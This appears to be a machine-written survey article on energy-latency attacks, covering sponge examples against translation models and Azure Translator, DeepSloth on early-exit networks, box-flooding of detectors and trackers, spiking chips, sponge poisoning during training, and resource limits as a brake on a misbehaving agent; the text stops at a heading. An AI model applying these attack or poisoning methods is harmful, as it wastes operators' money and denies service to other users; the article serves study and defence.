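# Energy-latency and resource exhaustion attacks on neural networks, and resource limits as an emergency brake

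## What a neural network's answer costs, and how that cost can be attacked

An energy-latency attack makes a neural network spend far more time or electricity on an input than on an ordinary input of the same size. It is a kind of resource exhaustion attack, which uses up the computing capacity, memory or money that a service runs on. The attacker usually does not care what the network answers. The answer may be correct but arrive late, cost the victim a lot of money, or tie up hardware that other people were waiting for. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) described what they believed to be the first such attacks on machine learning. Much of the later work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because their answers have no fixed length and most of the time and electricity they use depends on that length.

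### How a language model produces an answer

Inference means running a trained network on an input to get an output. A simple image classifier does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every picture of a given size, because each picture passes through the same layers. The amount varies for a language model, which generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a stop token, which marks the end of the answer, or the answer reaches the operator's length limit. The text the model processes at each step is called its context, and it consists of the user's prompt, any instructions or documents, and the answer so far.

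If the stop token had the same probability $q$ at every step, the average answer would be $1/q$ tokens long, and lowering $q$ from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000 would make it 100 times longer. In reality, the probability depends on the text, so an attacker who controls some of the text may be able to lower it.

To write each token, the model also has to relate it to every earlier one, an operation known as attention. It does so through two sets of numbers per earlier token, the keys and the values. Recomputing these at every step would be wasteful, so the server holds them in memory, in the KV cache, for as long as the request runs. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the size of the cache in bytes as

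$$M_{KV} = 2 \times L \times h \times d \times p \times n$$

for $L$ layers, $h$ attention heads that store keys and values, $d$ numbers per head, $p$ bytes per number and $n$ tokens. The 2 is there because keys and values each take up space. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this works out at a third of a megabyte per token. A text of 128,000 tokens needs about 42 GB, more than half the memory of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

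The server processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, then generates the answer one token at a time. Generating for a single user leaves most of the chip's computing capacity idle, because each step has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce one token. Servers therefore process many requests together in each step and add a new request as soon as one finishes (Yang and Armour, 2026, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*).

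The caches of all running requests have to fit into the same memory, so a request with a large cache leaves less room for other people's requests. When Yang and Armour let four models write answers of up to 128,000 tokens, the number of requests running at once fell to between 19% and 37% of its starting level, while the chips still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power. Each token in the last 8,000-token stretch took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as a token in the first.

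### Operations, energy, time and money

A model with $N$ active parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, which in many current models is only part of the total. *KV Prediction for Improved Time to First Token* (2024) credits the $2N$ estimate to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. A model with 70 billion active parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, which comes to 42 trillion for an answer of 300 tokens and 4,200 trillion for one of 30,000.

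The rule of thumb leaves out attention, which gets more expensive as the text grows. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting electrocardiograms with language models, gives the extra operations for an answer of $n$ tokens after a prompt of $T$ tokens as

$$4Lw\left(nT + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\right)$$

where $w$ is the width of the model, the count of numbers that represent one token inside it. The squared term appears because every new token has one more predecessor to look back at than the token before it. Putting in the dimensions of Llama 3 70B (80 layers, width 8,192) and a prompt of 500 tokens gives these figures for writing the answer:

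| | 300-token answer | 30,000-token answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations from the $2N$ rule | 42 trillion | 4,200 trillion | 100 |
| Operations in attention | 0.5 trillion | 1,200 trillion | about 2,400 |
| Both together | 42.5 trillion | 5,400 trillion | about 127 |
| KV cache at the end | 0.26 GB | 10 GB | about 38 |

Attention accounts for a negligible share of the computation in the short answer but more than a fifth of it in the long one. In a model this wide, attention takes more computation per token than everything else combined once the context passes roughly 49,000 tokens, according to a similar count in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025).

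Operations are only a rough guide to energy, though. Reading the 500-token prompt takes about 70 trillion operations, more than writing the 300-token answer does. But *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that total energy stayed at about 440 joules as the prompt grew from 16 to 2,048 tokens, with the answer fixed at 256. Nearly all of that energy went into writing the answer token by token. According to the model in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), the energy for arithmetic during writing grows in proportion to the answer's length, while reads from the KV cache grow with the square of that length.

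In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy use of full-scale services by simulating models of more than 200 billion parameters on busy servers. The median was 0.31 watt-hours per query when a typical answer was 300 tokens long, and 3.91 watt-hours when it was 5,000. The second figure is probably too low, because the simulation assumed that servers do not slow down further beyond 4,000 tokens. A service with a billion queries a day would use 0.7 gigawatt-hours a day if all the answers were short and 1.7 if one in ten were long, so a small share of long answers can account for most of the total, with or without an attacker.

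When the same model runs on the same machine, a longer answer takes more time, energy and memory, and more money if the provider bills by the token. In other comparisons, one of these can rise without the others. A request waiting in a queue takes time but uses hardly any energy. Yang and Armour found that a small desktop machine used 53% to 62% as much energy as a workstation card for the same work, but took much longer. They also found two models that wrote nearly the same number of tokens but differed 23-fold in energy use, so token counts are a poor way to compare energy use across models.

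Chips are a larger expense than electricity. For four types of hardware at equal speed, Yang and Armour put the price of the chips at roughly $24,000 to $34,000 and the yearly power bill at $500 to $1,700. These are second-hand prices and leave out cooling and the rest of the data centre, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the main cost of an attack is wasted time on expensive chips rather than wasted power.

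### Amplification, and whether an attack pays

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field, define the amplification factor as the cost of the attacked input divided by the median cost of comparable ordinary ones:

$$AF_M = \frac{M(x^{adv})}{\text{median } M(x_0)}$$

$M$ can be tokens, seconds, joules or any other measure of resource use. "Comparable" means the same model, settings, hardware and load, and a similar task whose answer would normally be about as long. Choosing ordinary inputs whose answers are as long as the one produced under attack would hide the effect being studied.

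An amplification factor means little unless its measure is stated. The two answers in the table above differ by a factor of 100 in tokens, 127 in operations and 38 in memory. The baseline matters too, because lengthening an answer from 2 tokens to 200 is also a hundredfold amplification but would put no noticeable load on a server.

Whether an attack pays depends on a different ratio, the extra cost to the victim over the cost to the attacker, both in the same unit. Gu and colleagues complain that most papers report only the victim's side. They want the attacker's one-time preparation counted separately from the cost of each attempt, and failed attempts included. Suppose preparation costs $D$ and each of $k$ attempts costs $c$. If a share $s$ of them succeeds and each success costs the victim an extra $v$, the ratio is

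$$R = \frac{s\,k\,v}{D + k\,c}$$

As an invented example, if preparation costs $100, each attempt costs 1 cent, half of the attempts succeed and each success does 10 cents of damage, the attacker breaks even in this sense at 2,500 attempts. With more attempts, $R$ rises towards 5 but never exceeds it.

An attacker who pays the provider's full price for every token spends at least as much as the provider does, as long as that price covers the provider's costs. Such an attack does no harm unless the requests crowd out other users. The ratio of the victim's cost to the attacker's gets large when somebody else pays: on a free tier, under a flat subscription, with a stolen account, or when the attacker plants a document that the victim's own system later reads. An attacker may also not care about the ratio. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker willing to spend heavily to delay a single action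 by a single vehicle.

### Where these attacks fit in computer security

Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by what they break. Confidentiality fails when secrets leak, integrity fails when a system does the wrong thing, and availability fails when a system is down or too slow for the people who need it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses nearly the same categories for machine learning but replaces confidentiality with "privacy". Altering a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign is an attack on integrity. Energy-latency attacks target availability and can leave the output correct, so a monitor that checks only the quality of answers may miss them.

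Attackers also differ in what they can see. In a white-box attack, they have the model's parameters and can calculate which change to an input will most increase energy use or response time. In a black-box attack, they can only send queries and observe the results, including the response time and often a token count. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Only some energy-latency attacks work with black-box access alone, though NIST describes the class as a whole this way. According to Gu and colleagues, white-box methods dominated the early research because optimising against known parameters is more direct. A white-box result on an open model is weak evidence about a commercial service that keeps its parameters secret, unless someone shows that the same input works there too.

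Denial of service means making a system unavailable or too slow for its legitimate users. Denial of wallet means running up the victim's bill, possibly without interrupting the service. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), covers both, as well as copying a model by querying it. A company that automatically rents more machines as load rises is open to denial of wallet, because its service keeps running while its bill grows. A hard spending cap protects the company's money, but once an attacker uses up the budget, the service stops and the attack becomes a denial of service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the list's 2026 edition. The ranking relies heavily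 on practitioners' judgement, so the rise is better evidence of growing concern than of more attacks.

An attacker can get either result by flooding a service with requests or by crafting individual ones. Operators have long used rate limits and filters against floods. A crafted request gets past these defences because it is of ordinary size and arrives at an ordinary rate, and the extra work starts only inside the model. Gu and colleagues liken it to older attacks on conventional software, in which a short, carefully chosen string makes a text-matching routine run a huge search. Token flooding, which overloads a service by sending it or making it produce very large numbers of tokens, can work either way. A service can also be overloaded without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the reasoning model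 DeepSeek-R1, whose service faltered at its launch in January 2025 because traffic was heavy and the computation each answer needed had been underestimated.

### Scarcity as a weapon and as a brake

One question is whether deployed AI services are in real danger, given that their operators can cap answers, charge by the token and buy more hardware. Another is whether deliberately limiting resources could stop an agent that is doing harm, if a shortage can stop a chatbot. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, calls tools and reads what they return, and every step needs tokens, memory and time on a chip.

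Defenders can use resource limits in three ways, which differ in who controls the resource and when they act. A limit set in advance, such as a timeout, a quota or a token budget (a fixed total that a request, task or agent may use), applies to everybody. It works without detecting an attack, but the operator has to guess how much legitimate work will need.

Traps are meant for agents that belong to someone else. A defender doesn't control the computers an intruding agent runs on, but can choose what the agent finds. One option is a tarpit, a decoy that keeps the agent busy with worthless work at its owner's expense.

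Only those who operate or host a running agent can withdraw its resources. They can cancel its remaining budget, throttle it (for example, by limiting how much it may use per minute) or take away its machines. This works as an emergency brake only if someone notices in time that the agent has gone wrong and the agent has no other source of computing power.

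## Sponge examples: inputs that cost more than their size suggests

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "sponge example" in 2020, in a paper they revised in 2021, for an input crafted for an energy-latency attack. They started from the "energy gap", the difference between the energy a network uses on an average input and on the worst input of the same size. Chip and software designers had worked for years to lower the average, often with shortcuts that save energy on most inputs. An input on which the shortcuts fail takes more energy to process, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

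### Rare strings and missing zeros

One shortcut is tokenization. Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has single tokens for common words but only fragments for rare ones. The paper's example is the word "Athazagoraphobia", whose 16 letters become 4 tokens. With one letter mistyped, it becomes 7 tokens, and some 16-character strings can become 16. In a translation model, the paper's main target, attention makes the work grow roughly with the product of the input and output lengths in tokens. Strange input can also make the translation very long. An attacker can use both effects to increase the work without adding characters to the input.

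The other shortcut is in the hardware. Many networks, especially those for images, pass their intermediate values (activations) through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Some chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero and compressing the zeros when they move data to and from memory. An input that produces fewer zeros (a higher activation density) reduces these savings. The network's nominal calculation is the same, but the chip can skip less of it.

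Shumailov and colleagues connect both routes to a standard formula for the energy $E$ that a chip uses in time $t$:

$$E = (P_{static} + P_{dynamic}) \times t, \qquad P_{dynamic} = \alpha\, C\, V^2 f$$

Static power is the power a circuit leaks even when idle, and it rises with temperature. Dynamic power comes from switching and depends on the share of the circuit that is active ($\alpha$), the capacitance $C$, the supply voltage $V$ and the clock frequency $f$. Sponge examples directly increase $\alpha$ and the running time $t$, because more operations and memory accesses keep more of the chip busy for longer. They affect temperature and frequency indirectly. Some attacks heated a graphics processor (GPU) past the point where it slows itself down for protection, and a few crashed its driver. Slowing the GPU down increased total energy use because the job took so much longer.

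### How the search works

For text, Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It starts with a pool of random strings, scores each by the operations, time or energy needed to process it, and keeps the top 10% as parents. It then makes new strings by joining the left part of one parent to the right part of another, changes some of the words at random and scores the new pool. Estimating the number of operations requires access to the model, but measuring time or energy does not, so the method also works as a black-box attack.

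For images, a white-box attacker can use a more direct method and calculate how each pixel affects the activations. The attack minimises

$$-\sum_{l} \lVert a_l \rVert_2$$

where $a_l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$ and the double bars denote its length as a vector. Minimising the negative sum makes the activations as large as possible in all layers at once. This is a stand-in for the real aim, which is to have few zeros. The method doesn't carry over to text, since a character can't change by a tiny amount in the way a pixel can.

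Preparing sponge examples takes many runs of the model. The main text experiments used pools of 1,000 strings for 1,000 rounds, or on the order of a million runs, although most searches levelled off within 100 rounds. If an ordinary run uses one unit and a sponge example uses 30, the victim loses 29 extra units per request, and the damage exceeds the million units used in preparation only after about 34,000 requests. Stopping the search after 100 rounds reduces this to about 3,400.

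### What the tests on language models found

The white-box results depend heavily on the task. The table gives GPU energy use as a multiple of the energy used for ordinary text of the same length. The first three are classification tasks, in which the model picks a label and writes no text.

| Task | Characters | Random strings | Sponge examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 15 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
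| | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 15 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | 50 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 15 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| Translation, English to French | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Translation, English to German (older model) | 15 | 1.6 | 27.8 |
| Translation, English to German (newer model) | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 |
| Translation, English to Russian | 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 |

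Three of the four translation models used 26 to 31 times as much energy and took 23 to 26 times as long. Energy use and running time barely changed for short inputs to the grammar and inference tasks. The pronoun task is an exception among the classifiers, which shows that models without long outputs can also be at risk.

Three translation models probably ended up so close together because their sponge examples all hit the same ceiling, most likely the longest translation that the software allowed. On a simulated chip, the energy of these examples varied by less than 0.1 millijoules around averages of roughly 48,000 to 50,000, while the energy of ordinary sentences varied by about a fifth or more. Inputs found by a random search would be unlikely to agree so closely without a shared limit. If so, the factor of 26 to 31 depends on the software's length setting as much as on the attack.

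Random strings already used more resources than ordinary text in every row, because no tokeniser has efficient tokens for gibberish. On the grammar and inference tasks they used almost as much as the optimised strings, so the search added little, but it added a great deal for three of the translation models.

Attackers who could only measure time or energy also succeeded. Against the English-to-French model, a search guided by GPU time found strings that also raised energy use on the simulated chip. Time measurements were noisier than energy measurements because they depend on the state of the hardware at that moment.

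Results were much weaker for what the paper calls a blind adversary, who can neither see nor measure the target model and has to reuse strings found elsewhere. Shumailov and colleagues took strings optimised on one English-to-German model, where they used 41 times the normal GPU energy, and tested them on three other translation models. Across a GPU, a CPU and the simulated chip, time or energy rose to between 1.6 and 3.3 times the baseline. GPU energy was 2.8 times the baseline for the French model, 1.8 for the newer German model and 2.7 for the Russian model. The random strings in the table reached 2.7, 1.4 and 2.8 on the same models. The two tests were separate and had different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but a blind attacker seems to have gained little over sending random strings.

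Readers may come across larger figures for this work, but the revised paper's tables are the ones to use. *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks* (2020), a Schneier on Security blog post from the week after the first version came out, includes the researchers' summary, in which language systems slow down "over 100 times". The abstract in the paper's online listing still gives a factor of 10 to 200 for energy, but the revised paper's abstract gives 30. The high numbers came from the chip simulator, which in the first version estimated 4.3 millijoules for an ordinary 30-character grammar input and 39.5 times that for the attack. In the revision, the figure for the ordinary input rose to 509 millijoules and the factor fell to 1.3.

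### The Azure Translator test

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Translator, without knowing anything about its model. They kept every input to 50 characters and ran the genetic search for 50 rounds with a pool of 500, scoring inputs by response time. Ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average. All four runs found strings that took several seconds, and the slowest took about 6 seconds, hence the often-quoted factor of 6,000. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long, and Azure's confidence scores for the sponge translations were above 0.9.

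This was evidence that a black-box attack can work on a deployed product, but much of the 6,000-fold increase comes from the very low baseline of 1 millisecond. On the researchers' own GPU, an ordinary translation took between 50 and 250 milliseconds, depending on the model. Microsoft may have had much faster systems. But the researchers suspected that Azure stored earlier answers and returned them when the same text came in again, and if the baseline also included stored answers, 1 millisecond isn't how long the model took to run. Measured against 50 to 250 milliseconds, 6 seconds is still a large increase, of 24 to 120 times, and is closer to what the white-box tests found.

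The suspected cache also made the attack harder. Strings that had been slow became fast when sent again, so the attacker had to keep searching for new ones.

The paper's threat model assumes no rate limit, and the experiments and preliminary tests took about 200,000 paid queries. Shumailov and colleagues sent one request at a time, at night, to limit the load on Azure. The test therefore measured how long a single customer waited for an answer, but not whether other customers were affected, as they would be in a denial of service. The researchers could not see Azure's energy use, and their estimate that it also rose by a factor in the thousands rests on the same baseline.

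The researchers reported the weakness to Microsoft before publishing, and together they had sponge examples added to a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. The paper proposes a cut-off on the energy or time spent on each input as a defence.

### Why image classifiers hardly react

The attack had little effect on image classifiers. Shumailov and colleagues tested it on seven well-known networks using ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best sponge images raised energy use by only 1 to 3% over natural photographs, even on a simulated chip designed to exploit zeros. On an ordinary processor, the increase for one small network was 1.5%, and distinguishing it from noise took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image. On a GPU, the readings fluctuated by more than 15%, which hid any effect.

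An image classifier resizes every picture to fixed dimensions and writes no text, so an attacker can't use the first method and can only reduce the number of zeros, which gains little. In the simulator, skipping zeros on natural photographs saved between 13% (ResNet-18) and 29% (DenseNet-161) of the energy. An image that produced no zeros would therefore use only about 15% to 41% more energy than a natural one, and no image can reach that limit in practice.

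Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that the sponge images consist mostly of flat areas of a single colour. So do the natural photographs with the highest activation density, such as pictures of open sky or underwater scenes. This is surprising at first, since one might expect a busy picture to activate more of the network.

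The explanation lies in three operations that follow one another in these networks. The first, convolution, compares small patches of the image with stored patterns. A flat patch matches none of them, so the results all lie close to zero. The second, batch normalisation, rescales and shifts the results by amounts fixed during training. A value $x$ comes out positive if it exceeds the threshold

$$\theta = \hat\mu - \frac{\beta\sqrt{\hat\sigma + \epsilon}}{\gamma}$$

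where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and variance recorded in training, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Müller and Quiring found that $\theta$ is more often negative than positive in common networks. The tight cluster of values around zero then lies above the threshold as a whole, and the third operation, ReLU, has nothing to set to zero. A busy picture gives widely spread values, of which a good part lies below the threshold and disappears.

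This makes the slow search unnecessary. The genetic method took 25 to 106 minutes to find one sponge image, depending on the network, and the gradient method took 23 to 136. Müller and Quiring instead drew nearly uniform pixels at random, which took almost no time and raised the share of non-zero activations in ResNet-18 from 59% to 71%. The genetic method reached 67%. Picking the ImageNet pictures that produced the most non-zero activations gave 68% and took less than a second per picture, and those are ordinary photographs that no filter would flag. Both kinds of image also worked on networks other than the one they were made or picked for.

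These attacks take little computation, but they are still weak. Müller and Quiring measured activation density rather than energy, and in the simulator of Shumailov and colleagues, a rise in density from 60% to 69% in the same network increased energy use by only 3%. Müller and Quiring also give two reasons to doubt that a better image exists. An attacker has less control over the activations in deeper layers, and even in the first layer the stored patterns differ too much for a single image to match them all. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) avoided the limits of the input by tampering with the training instead.

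### Networks that stop early on easy inputs

Vision systems are easier to attack when the amount of computation depends on the picture. A multi-exit network, for example, has small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers, so only hard pictures go through every layer.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, set out to close these exits with changes to the image too small to see. They found first that conventional adversarial attacks, which aim at a wrong answer, don't do this. Such attacks often made the networks stop *sooner*, because a network that is confidently wrong is still confident. Their own attack, DeepSloth, aims at doubt. It looks for a small change $v$ to the image $x$ that minimises

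$$\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(F_i(x+v),\, \bar{y}\big), \qquad \bar{y} = \left(\tfrac{1}{m}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{m}\right)$$

$F_i$ is the output of the $i$-th exit, $m$ is the number of categories, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from $\bar{y}$, which gives every category the same probability. An exit that assigns all categories equal probability never reaches the confidence required to stop the computation there.

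Hong and colleagues compare networks using a score called efficacy, which is close to 1 when nearly all pictures leave the network early and 0 when none do. DeepSloth lowered it from 0.77 to 0.01 for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy also fell from 88% to 13%, so the victim would soon notice. The slowdown doesn't depend on wrong answers, since a variant that favours the correct category lowered efficacy to 0.02 and left accuracy at 81%.

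A picture that misses every exit takes about as much computation as it would in the same network without exits, so the attacker can do little more than cancel the savings. The attack does more damage when the network is split between two machines. Hong and colleagues considered a small device that runs the layers up to the first exit and sends a picture to the cloud only if the prediction at that exit has low confidence. Normally the device sent 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96%, and the delay rose to about 11 milliseconds, or 22 times as long. On a harder set of pictures, where the device already sent 67% without an attack, the delay rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds. The factor of 1.5 to 5 in the paper's abstract is the ratio of the victim's added delay to the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker's own GPU needed to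 prepare each picture.

These results depend on full knowledge of the network and a fresh calculation for every picture. A single fixed pattern, which an attacker could compute once and add to everything a hacked camera sends, lowered efficacy by only 3 to 21%. Patterns tailored to one category lowered it by 8 to 50%. When images prepared on one network were used against another, efficacy fell from 0.77 to 0.63 in one direction and from 0.89 to 0.87 in the other.

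Training the network on attacked images raised its efficacy under attack from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44, but lowered its accuracy on normal images from 89% to about 72%. In most versions, the network also used its early exits less on normal images.

### Object detectors flooded with boxes

An object detector, such as the one in a driver-assistance system, draws a box around each car or pedestrian. The network proposes many overlapping boxes for the same object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression compares them and keeps the best. The network does nearly the same amount of computation for any picture, but the clean-up gets slower with every extra box. In the worst case, according to *Event Burst Trigger* (2026), the clean-up work grows with the square of the number of boxes. A hundred boxes make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so ten times as many boxes can mean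 about a hundred times as many comparisons.

*Phantom Sponges* (2022) exploited this with a single pattern that works on any image and makes the detector report many objects that aren't there. Another attack, Overload, exploits the same weakness. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of such attacks increasing running time up to tenfold while the real objects are still detected. *Phantom Sponges* had first tried Shumailov and colleagues' approach of increasing the resources used by the network itself, but this failed, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026).

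Newer detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR have dropped the clean-up step. They learn to propose one box per object, always from the same fixed number of slots. *TrackFlood* tested whether this solves the problem, using a small Nvidia computer of the type found in robots and vehicles. The detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal under every attack, so the change does protect the detector itself. But vehicles also need a tracker, a program that links the boxes in one frame to the boxes in the next. The tracker has to compare every new box with every object it is already following, and false objects stay on its list for some time.

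The attack by Gu and colleagues therefore rewards many boxes that lie far apart. For most of the detectors it maximises

$$\sum_i w_i + \lambda\big(\mathrm{Var}_w(b_x) + \mathrm{Var}_w(b_y)\big), \qquad w_i = \sigma\big(\alpha(c_i - \tau)\big)$$

$c_i$ is the detector's confidence in box $i$, and $\tau$ is the confidence at which a box counts as a detection. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between them into a number near 0 when $c_i$ is below $\tau$ and near 1 when it is above, so the first sum is a smooth count of detections. The variances of the box positions $b_x$ and $b_y$ measure how widely the boxes are scattered. A tracker may merge neighbouring boxes into one object, but it has to follow widely scattered boxes as separate objects.

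Adding a fixed pattern too faint to see (at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel) made the detector and tracker together take 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with ByteTrack, a common tracker. Every frame still met the 33-millisecond deadline for 30 frames per second. A pattern four times as strong made them take 6.9 times as long with the most affected detector, and 62% of frames missed the deadline. Two other trackers took more than 13 times as long and missed every deadline. These white-box results, from digitally altered frames of recorded drives, support a concern about on-board computers with little time to spare, but the system met its deadlines when the pattern was faint enough for an attacker to hide.

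### Spiking networks

The second route, reducing the number of zeros, is most effective on hardware whose energy use depends almost entirely on activity. Spiking neural networks send brief pulses between their units, and chips built for them, such as Intel's Loihi, do almost nothing where no pulse arrives. This makes them attractive for always-on, battery-powered sensors, but it also means that energy use rises almost in proportion to the number of pulses an input triggers.

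Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three such networks, which recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. The inputs came from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness, and from a simulated artificial ear. Attacks tailored to each recording multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 and left at least 98% of the predictions unchanged. In the gesture network, this required changing only 0.11% of the input. The user of such a device would get correct answers at the normal speed, but the battery would run down faster.

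However, tailoring a single 1.45-second gesture took about 4 minutes on a data-centre GPU, which is too slow for attacking a live sensor. Raptis and Stratigopoulos consider a fixed pattern the realistic threat. It takes about a minute to compute, and an attacker could add it to every input through a hacked sensor driver or perhaps a fixed light in the camera's view. They tested it only as a digital change to recorded data. It raised the number of operations by 9 to 24% and lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, so it was weaker and easier to notice than tailored inputs.

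The energy figures are estimates. Raptis and Stratigopoulos multiplied the number of operations by Intel's published figure of 23.6 trillionths of a joule per operation and left out the power that the chip draws regardless of activity, so the percentage increase on a real device would be smaller. They calculate that a gesture sensor making one prediction per second would lose about 7 watt-hours a year to the fixed pattern, less than a phone battery holds. That loss could matter for a sensor meant to run for years on a small battery, but hardly anywhere else.

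### Which hardware is exposed today

Attacks on activation density need a chip or program that takes advantage of zeros in the activations. The standard routines on data-centre GPUs generally don't, as Gu and colleagues point out in their survey, so dense activations take little or no extra energy or time on those machines. Nvidia's A100 can speed up networks with zeros in their parameters, but the parameters are the same for every input and the attacker can't change them. Müller and Quiring list the exceptions: the AI processor in Samsung's flagship phones, a number of research designs, and some software for ordinary processors. On such hardware, the evidence so far suggests that the attacks add a few percent to the energy use of image classifiers. Spiking chips are more vulnerable, but few products use them.

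The other weaknesses exist on any type of chip. Early exits, box clean-up and tracking take longer when there is more to process, and the danger is greatest where a late answer is as bad as a wrong one, as in a moving vehicle. Text generation is also vulnerable, and it lets an attacker add the most computation. The sponge examples of 2020 caused large increases in energy use and latency in translation models with 15 characters of input and, it seems, a modest limit on the output. Current language models accept whole books and can write tens of thousands of tokens in reply. They also follow instructions, so an attacker no longer needs a genetic search through gibberish to get a long answer.

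## Extra cost planted in a model before it is used

An attacker who tampers with a model before it goes into service can make it use extra resources without crafting a resource-intensive input for every request. The altered parameters can increase resource use on every input or only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a phrase the attacker chose in advance. Security researchers call a hidden reaction to a trigger a backdoor. The attacker may tamper with the training data, the training process or the finished parameters.

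### Sponge poisoning

Cinà and colleagues presented sponge poisoning in 2022 and published a journal version in 2025. In their scenario, a company pays an outside firm to train an image classifier, checks the classifier's accuracy and installs it on a chip that skips zeros. A dishonest firm wants the classifier to pass the check but produce as few zeros as possible on ordinary pictures.

Training adjusts the parameters $w$ to make a measure of error, the loss, as small as possible. The attacker subtracts a second term from it:

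$$\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}(x,y,w) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

$D$ is the whole training set, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on picture $x$ with correct label $y$, $P$ is the part of the set for which the attacker controls the updates, and $E$ is the number of non-zero activations. Because $E$ is subtracted, minimizing the expression pushes $E$ up, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts relative to accuracy.

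A plain count would not work as $E$. Training follows slopes, and a count has none, since it jumps from 0 to 1 when an activation leaves zero and is flat everywhere else. Cinà and colleagues use a smooth substitute:

$$E(x,w) = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \frac{\phi_{k,j}^2}{\phi_{k,j}^2+\sigma}$$

Here $\phi_{k,j}$ is activation number $j$ in layer $k$, and $\sigma$ is a small constant. With $\sigma = 0.0001$, an activation of 0 counts as 0, one of 0.01 counts as 0.5 and one of 0.1 counts as 0.99. A smaller $\sigma$ makes the formula closer to a true count, but it also brings back the jump, and the attack gets weaker.

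Cinà and colleagues also tried the objective that Shumailov and colleagues had used for images, which rewards large activations. It hardly raised energy use in any test, and it lowered one network's accuracy on celebrity faces from 77% to 19%. Rewarding large activations conflicts with weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps parameters small. The smooth count of activations avoids this conflict because a tiny activation counts almost as much as a big one.

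The table shows results for the stronger settings of $\lambda$, with the attacker controlling 15% of the updates. The energy ratio is the energy used with zero-skipping divided by the energy used without it, so a ratio of 1 means zero-skipping saves no energy. All energy figures come from Shumailov and colleagues' chip simulator.

| Pictures | Network | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Extra energy | Accuracy, clean → poisoned |
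|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 23% | 92.3% → 90.9% |
| | VGG-16 | 0.69 → 0.89 | 30% | 88.0% → 87.9% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | ResNet-18 | 0.77 → 0.97 | 26% | 94.7% → 92.9% |
| | VGG-16 | 0.71 → 0.96 | 35% | 93.3% → 93.2% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | ResNet-18 | 0.67 → 0.98 | 46% | 76.2% → 78.1% |
| | VGG-16 | 0.63 → 0.98 | 57% | 77.1% → 79.7% |

Controlling 5% of the updates gave almost the same increases, 22 to 56%. These are far larger than the 1 to 3% increases from sponge images. The increase for VGG-16 on celebrity faces is close to the maximum of about 60%, at which the chip saves nothing.

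A buyer who checks only accuracy would probably accept any of these models. An energy limit in the contract gives limited protection, because the attacker can lower $\lambda$ to stay under it. The buyer also doesn't know how much energy a clean model would have used, since the clean ratios in the table range from 0.63 to 0.77.

Sponge poisoning was tested on image classifiers, and it increases computation without a trigger. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues wrongly describe it as a backdoor that lengthens the output of language models.

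### Editing a finished model

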